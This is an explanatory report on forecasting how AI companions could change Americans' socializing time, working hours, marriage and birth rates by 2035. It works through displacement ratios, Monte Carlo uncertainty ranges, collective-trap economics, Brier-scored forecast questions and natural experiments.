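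The high case is an outer limit and barely possible. Its users would each lose 60 minutes of socializing a day, but the average adult socializes for only about 32. If every new user stopped socializing altogether, the average loss across all adults would be 0.24 × 31.8, or 7.6 minutes. It could reach the high case's 14 minutes only if the people whom new users stopped seeing found almost nobody else to socialize with. The ratio of 0.5 also assumes that screens caused the whole decline in socializing since 2003.

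If AI-made entertainment adds 5 minutes a day to the average adult's screen time beyond the old trend, and each extra minute displaces 0.07 minutes of socializing, as television did in Java, then adults lose another 0.35 minutes of socializing a day. This brings the central loss to about 1 minute and the central forecast for 2035 to about 26 minutes of socializing a day.

Switching between the flat and declining baselines changes the 2035 figure by 4.6 minutes, more than four times the effect of AI in the central case. In the high case, the effect of AI is about three times that of the choice of baseline.

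According to Murphy and colleagues, 25% of people aged 18 to 29 in the AP-NORC poll had ever used AI for company, compared with 16% of all adults. If daily use follows the same pattern, daily use among young adults rises about 1.6 times as much as among all adults, or by 24 percentage points in the central case and 38 in the high case.

| Ages 15 to 24 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of socializing lost to AI companions | 1.1 | 23 |
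| 2035 level, flat baseline of 35 minutes | 33.9 | 12 |
| 2035 level, declining baseline of 25.6 minutes | 24.5 | 3 |

In the central case, AI reduces young adults' socializing by 3% or 4%, depending on the baseline. The two baselines differ by more than 9 minutes, so whether the long decline in young people's socializing continues matters far more than AI does. In the high case, young adults on the declining baseline would almost stop socializing in person, which is another reason to treat that case as an upper limit.

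### Work

In the estimates for work, one dose of better leisure for people under 50 added about 2 hours a week, or 17 minutes a day, to young men's computing. To apply this to AI, the forecaster has to assume that the pull away from work grows in proportion to the extra minutes people spend on leisure when it improves.

In the central case, an additional 24% of young adults spend 45 minutes a day with an AI companion, which averages 11 minutes a day across all young adults. AI-made entertainment adds 5 minutes, for a total of 16 minutes, or about one dose. In the high case, the total is about 51 minutes, or three doses. For people over 50, a dose is defined as the arrival of television, which came to take up hours of the day, so AI amounts to only a small fraction of a dose.

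| Group | Change in hours, central | Change in hours, high |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21 to 30 | −1% | −6.6% |
| Women aged 21 to 30 | −0.4% | −3% |
| Adults aged 31 to 50 | −0.1% | −2% |
| Adults over 50 | About 0 | −0.3% |

The high figure for young men, nearly two and a half hours a week, comes from tripling the largest published effect. But some of their time with AI would replace games and television they already enjoy, so a range of 0 to −3% is more believable.

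The deactivation experiment is weak evidence that the effects are small. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap in working time, unlike the gap in socializing, did not grow over the two weeks. But ordinary assistants also help people work, so the experiment can't rule out a slow effect of companions on jobs.

### Marriage and births

The forecast for births in 2035 starts from the 9-point rise in users expected by the end of 2030, which is about 14 points among young adults. If half of these new users treat the AI as a romantic partner, 7% of young men and 7% of young women have an AI partner, and about 14% of randomly matched couples include at least one such person. If births among those couples fall by 7%, total births fall by about 1%.

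The forecast ranges from a 4% fall to a 1% rise. The fall would occur if 15% of each sex had an AI partner and this caused a 14% reduction among couples with a user. The rise would come from better matchmaking and fertility treatment.

| Outcome in 2035 | Central | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Births | −1% | −4% to +1% |
| Total fertility rate | −0.016 | −0.065 to +0.016 |
| Share of Americans aged 25 to 44 who are married | −0.4 points | −1.5 to +0.4 points |

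These effects are small compared with the uncertainty in the baseline. The fertility baselines for 2035 range from 1.25 births per woman, if the fall since 2007 continues, to 1.62, if the rate stays at its 2023 level. Even in the high case, the effect on fertility is about a sixth of that gap. The married share fell by about half a percentage point a year between 2003 and 2024, so the central estimate of the effect on marriage is less than one year of that decline.

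The fall in births among couples with a user is the weakest estimate in the forecast, because it is based entirely on evidence about the iPhone.

Multiplying a percentage from the smartphone studies by the share of people who use AI counts adoption twice if the percentage already reflects how many people had the phone. For example, Myers and Hooper estimated that the iPhone lowered births by 6.6% at ages 20 to 24. That is the effect on everyone that age in the covered counties, where only about one in seven of them owned an iPhone in 2011. Multiplying it by the 24% of young adults who use AI gives a fall of 1.6%, which is too small because the 6.6% already includes the people without iPhones.

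Dividing by phone ownership gives an effect per user, but that figure still includes the phone's effects on contraception and on users' friends who had no phone, and those effects may not carry over to AI partners.

The estimate that the iPhone accounts for 33 to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate is also easy to misread. The percentages are shares of the decline, and the part attributed to the iPhone is 2.1 to 3.2 births per 1,000 women, or about 3 to 5% of the 2007 rate. Reading the estimate as a 33 to 52% drop in births overstates the effect by a factor of about ten.

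### Combining uncertain inputs

A central and a high case don't show how likely the outcomes between them are. To estimate that, a forecaster can give each input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The table shows three such draws for socializing.

| Draw | Rise in users | Minutes per user | Ratio | Minutes lost per adult |
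|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 points | 70 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 22 points | 38 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 points | 52 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that the rise in users is between 6 and 38 points, that each user spends 18 to 113 minutes, and that the ratio is between 0.025 and 0.4. The first two ranges run from the central value divided by 2.5 to the central value times 2.5, and the third is built the same way with a factor of 4.

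If each input follows a lognormal curve, on which doubling is as likely as halving, the result has an exact formula and the computer isn't needed. The 90% range of the product extends by a factor of

F = e^√((ln 2.5)² + (ln 2.5)² + (ln 4)²) = e^1.90 ≈ 6.7

The central loss is 0.7 minutes a day, with a 90% range of 0.1 to 4.5 minutes. The mean is about 1.3 minutes, nearly twice the central figure, because a few draws are very large. The loss exceeds 1.2 minutes in about three draws out of ten and exceeds the 4.6-minute gap between the baselines in about one in twenty. It reaches the high case in fewer than one in 200.

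The displacement ratio accounts for 53% of the variance in the forecast on the logarithmic scale, and the other two inputs account for 23% each. If the forecaster knew the ratio exactly, the top of the range would fall from 4.5 minutes to 2.5. Knowing the exact number of users would lower it only to 3.6. A good trial measuring the ratio would therefore improve the forecast more than another poll about use.

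The formula treats the inputs as independent, but faster progress in AI would probably raise both the number of users and their minutes of use. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the top of the range rises to 5.6 minutes. A simulation can include this correlation by drawing them together. It should also cap each user's loss at the time they originally spent socializing, which matters in about 3% of the draws. A lognormal distribution allows only positive values, so a forecaster who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI companions increase socializing should draw a negative ratio in a tenth of the runs.

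One person's ranges are usually too narrow. Murphy and colleagues asked each forecaster on the expert panel for a low, middle and high figure, fitted a curve to the three, and combined samples from everyone's curves into one distribution. Across all the questions, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement among them. If other forecasters disagreed that much about the loss of socializing, the variance would double and the top of the range would rise to nearly 10 minutes.

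### Errors that distort the result

The baseline already includes the 7% of adults who used AI for company in 2026. Multiplying by the full 22% expected in the central case, instead of the 15-point rise, counts those users twice and gives a loss of 1.0 minute instead of 0.7. The central case makes a smaller error in the opposite direction because it leaves out any increase in use among those existing users. If better products lead them to spend 15 more minutes a day with AI, the loss grows by about 0.1 minutes.

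Extrapolating from a short trial can produce much larger errors. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the gap in socializing time grew by 0.024 standard deviations a day. After a year at that pace, people would gain more than 12 hours of socializing a day. The trend must level off, but a two-week trial is too short to show when.

The same trial casts some doubt on the chain, which assumes that people who spend twice as long with AI lose twice as much socializing time. Participants who had used AI for more minutes a day did not have a larger drop in loneliness after stopping than lighter users did. This result is about loneliness, not socializing time, and the AI use was mostly practical. But if the loss depends on whether someone uses AI and not on how long, the forecaster should multiply the number of users by a fixed loss per user.

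If every minute with an AI replaced a minute with other people, a displacement ratio of 1, the central loss would rise to 6.8 minutes. But most of a day's free time doesn't involve company. In 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Americans spent 2.6 hours a day watching television and 35 minutes socializing and communicating, with the latter averaging about 26 minutes on weekdays and 55 on weekends and holidays. An hour with an AI therefore probably displaces less company on a weekday than on a weekend, and a forecaster with usage logs could check which days people use it.

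### Spillovers and collective traps

A forecast that leaves out the people around the user will be too low. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) uses an economic model of social media to show how this can happen, and why people may keep using a product that leaves them worse off. It starts from the fact that people who don't use a product may still suffer when others do.

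Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, can each go out in the evening or stay in with an AI companion. The table gives Ana's satisfaction, with an evening out together set at zero.

| | Ben goes out | Ben stays in with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes out | 0 | −3 |
| Ana stays in with AI | −2 | −1 |

If Ben stays in, Ana is better off staying in too, since −1 is better than −3. Ben faces the same choice, so both stay in, although both would prefer the evening out. Neither can fix this alone. In the model, a person is in a trap when two conditions hold:

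u(1, X) − p > u(0, X)

u(1, X) − p < 0

Here u is the person's satisfaction, the first number in brackets is 1 if they use the product and 0 if they don't, X is the share of other people using it, and p is the price. The first condition means they would rather use the product than be left out. The second means they would be happier if it didn't exist.

The usual way to value a product is to ask how much someone would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. For Ana, that is −1 − (−3) = 2, so the AI looks valuable. But she is worse off by 1 than she would be if nobody had one.

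Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to give up the app for four weeks while others kept it, and Instagram users wanted $47. The economists then offered to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at a university if two thirds of its students signed up. Users were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off without the app. Users of map apps still placed a positive value on theirs, which suggests that the result wasn't just due to how the economists asked.

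The same problem affects estimates of AI's value. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected that American chatbot users in 2026 would need to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month. That question holds everyone else's use constant, so even an accurate answer wouldn't show that users as a group are better off.

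In the model, a trial may find a ratio that is too low for forecasting socializing. If researchers pay only Ana to give up her AI, she goes out but Ben stays home with his, so her diary shows little change. If they pay both, Ana and Ben each gain an evening of socializing. Trials that recruit whole dormitories or groups of friends would capture this spillover, as Olken's comparison of whole villages did.

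The trap is probably weaker for AI companions than for social media. Students said they kept using TikTok and Instagram mainly because they feared missing out, and a private chat with an AI has no posts to miss. Non-users would be harmed only by having friends who are less available. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with AI companions.

The central ratio of 0.1 already allows for some spillover, but Wallsten's 0.05 does not. If half of the lost time was with non-users who found no one else to see, counting their loss as well raises 0.05 to 0.075.

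### Questions that can settle the forecast

The expert panel has also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68% of experts, 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters expected people to get worse. These answers don't indicate how large the change would be, and no data source could show who was right.

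A forecast question can be checked only if it names a threshold and the exact data series. Pandey reports that people aged 15 to 24 socialized for an hour a day 20 years ago, and Macmillan Learning's *1.7 Million Unspoken Words* gives 60 minutes for ages 15 to 25 in 2003. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use a narrower definition and get 53 minutes. A threshold of 30 minutes could be a large fall or a modest one, depending on the series.

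| Question | Source and date | Threshold for "yes" | Sample forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will more adults use AI for company every day? | Latest national poll in the 12 months before January 1, 2028 | At least 10% | 30% |
| Will socializing keep falling? | American Time Use Survey for 2029, due in mid-2030, "socializing and communicating", ages 15 and over | 0.56 hours a day or less | 59% |
| Will young men work less although pay is rising? | Current Population Survey averages for 2030, due in early 2031, men aged 25 to 34 | Participation at least 1 point below 2025, with higher median weekly earnings after inflation | 10% |
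| Will births keep falling? | CDC final birth data for 2030, due in mid-2031 | Total fertility rate below 1.50 | 60% |

The sample forecast for the poll is lower than the panel's because the panel started from AP-NORC's 6%, while Pew's data suggest a lower figure. In a poll of 1,000 people with a true share of 10%, the 90% margin of error is about 1.6 points, so the poll could easily produce a "yes" even if the true share were 9%.

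The 59% for socializing is a weighted average of two baselines, one in which the old decline continues and one in which it has stopped. The published average was 0.58 hours, or 34.8 minutes, in 2025. If the decline continues and AI companions reduce the average by another 0.2 minutes by 2029, the true average will be about 33.0 minutes. Allowing for sampling error in both surveys, the chance of a published figure of 0.56 hours or less is then about 72%. If the decline has stopped, the chance is about 32%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) reported 35 minutes for 2024, which fits either baseline. A forecaster who thinks a continued decline is twice as likely as a stop gets (2 × 72 + 32) ÷ 3, or 59%.

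The same calculation gives 54% without any further growth in AI companionship, so we would learn a lot about the baseline and very little about AI from a "yes" in 2030. The question about births has the same problem. The question about work is more informative, because higher pay alongside lower participation is evidence against a lack of jobs being the cause, but young men could also leave the labor force for other reasons, such as illness or caring for children. None of the four questions measures the displacement ratio, which requires a large trial of companion users.

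Forecasters commonly score yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the poll before 2028 finds 8%, the 30% forecast scores 0.30² = 0.09. If it finds 12%, the score is 0.70² = 0.49.

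Suppose the four answers are no, yes, no and yes. The sample forecasts would then score 0.09, 0.17, 0.01 and 0.16, an average of 0.11. Much of that good result would be luck, because a forecaster whose probabilities were all exactly right would expect an average of about 0.20 on these questions. Separating skill from luck takes dozens of questions. Forecasters can get more questions by asking about each age group and about every year from 2027 on.

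### Policy changes as natural experiments

AI arrived too suddenly for rollout studies, and the best substitute would be rules that limit AI companions for some people and not others. If American states set limits on minors in different years, researchers could compare teenagers in states that acted early and late, before and after each law. An age limit of 18 would also let researchers compare people aged 17 and a half with people aged 18 and a half, who are otherwise much alike.

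China's ban on AI relationships for minors covers the whole country, so the main comparison available there is by age. But many Chinese students finish school at about 18, which changes how much free time they have. Researchers would need to check whether the gap between under-18s and over-18s changed more after July 2026 than it had in earlier years. Under-18s' accounts at Character.AI do not transfer to its new owner, so a similar comparison would be possible there if enough of those accounts were still in use. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many people lost a companion on the same day. Researchers could compare them with similar people who were attached to a different model.

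Such studies should look at users rather than whole populations. If 10% of teenagers use an AI companion for 45 minutes a day and a law stops them all, then at a ratio of 0.1, average socializing would rise by only 0.45 minutes a day. With one time diary from each person, researchers would need nearly 200,000 teenagers in each group for a margin of error that small. Among users alone, the expected gain is 4.5 minutes, and about 1,900 in each group would be enough.

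Because some teenagers will get around the limits, researchers have to record how much AI use fell. Dividing the rise in socializing by the fall in AI use gives the displacement ratio. If a law cuts average use by 20 minutes a day and socializing rises by 2 minutes, the ratio is 0.1.
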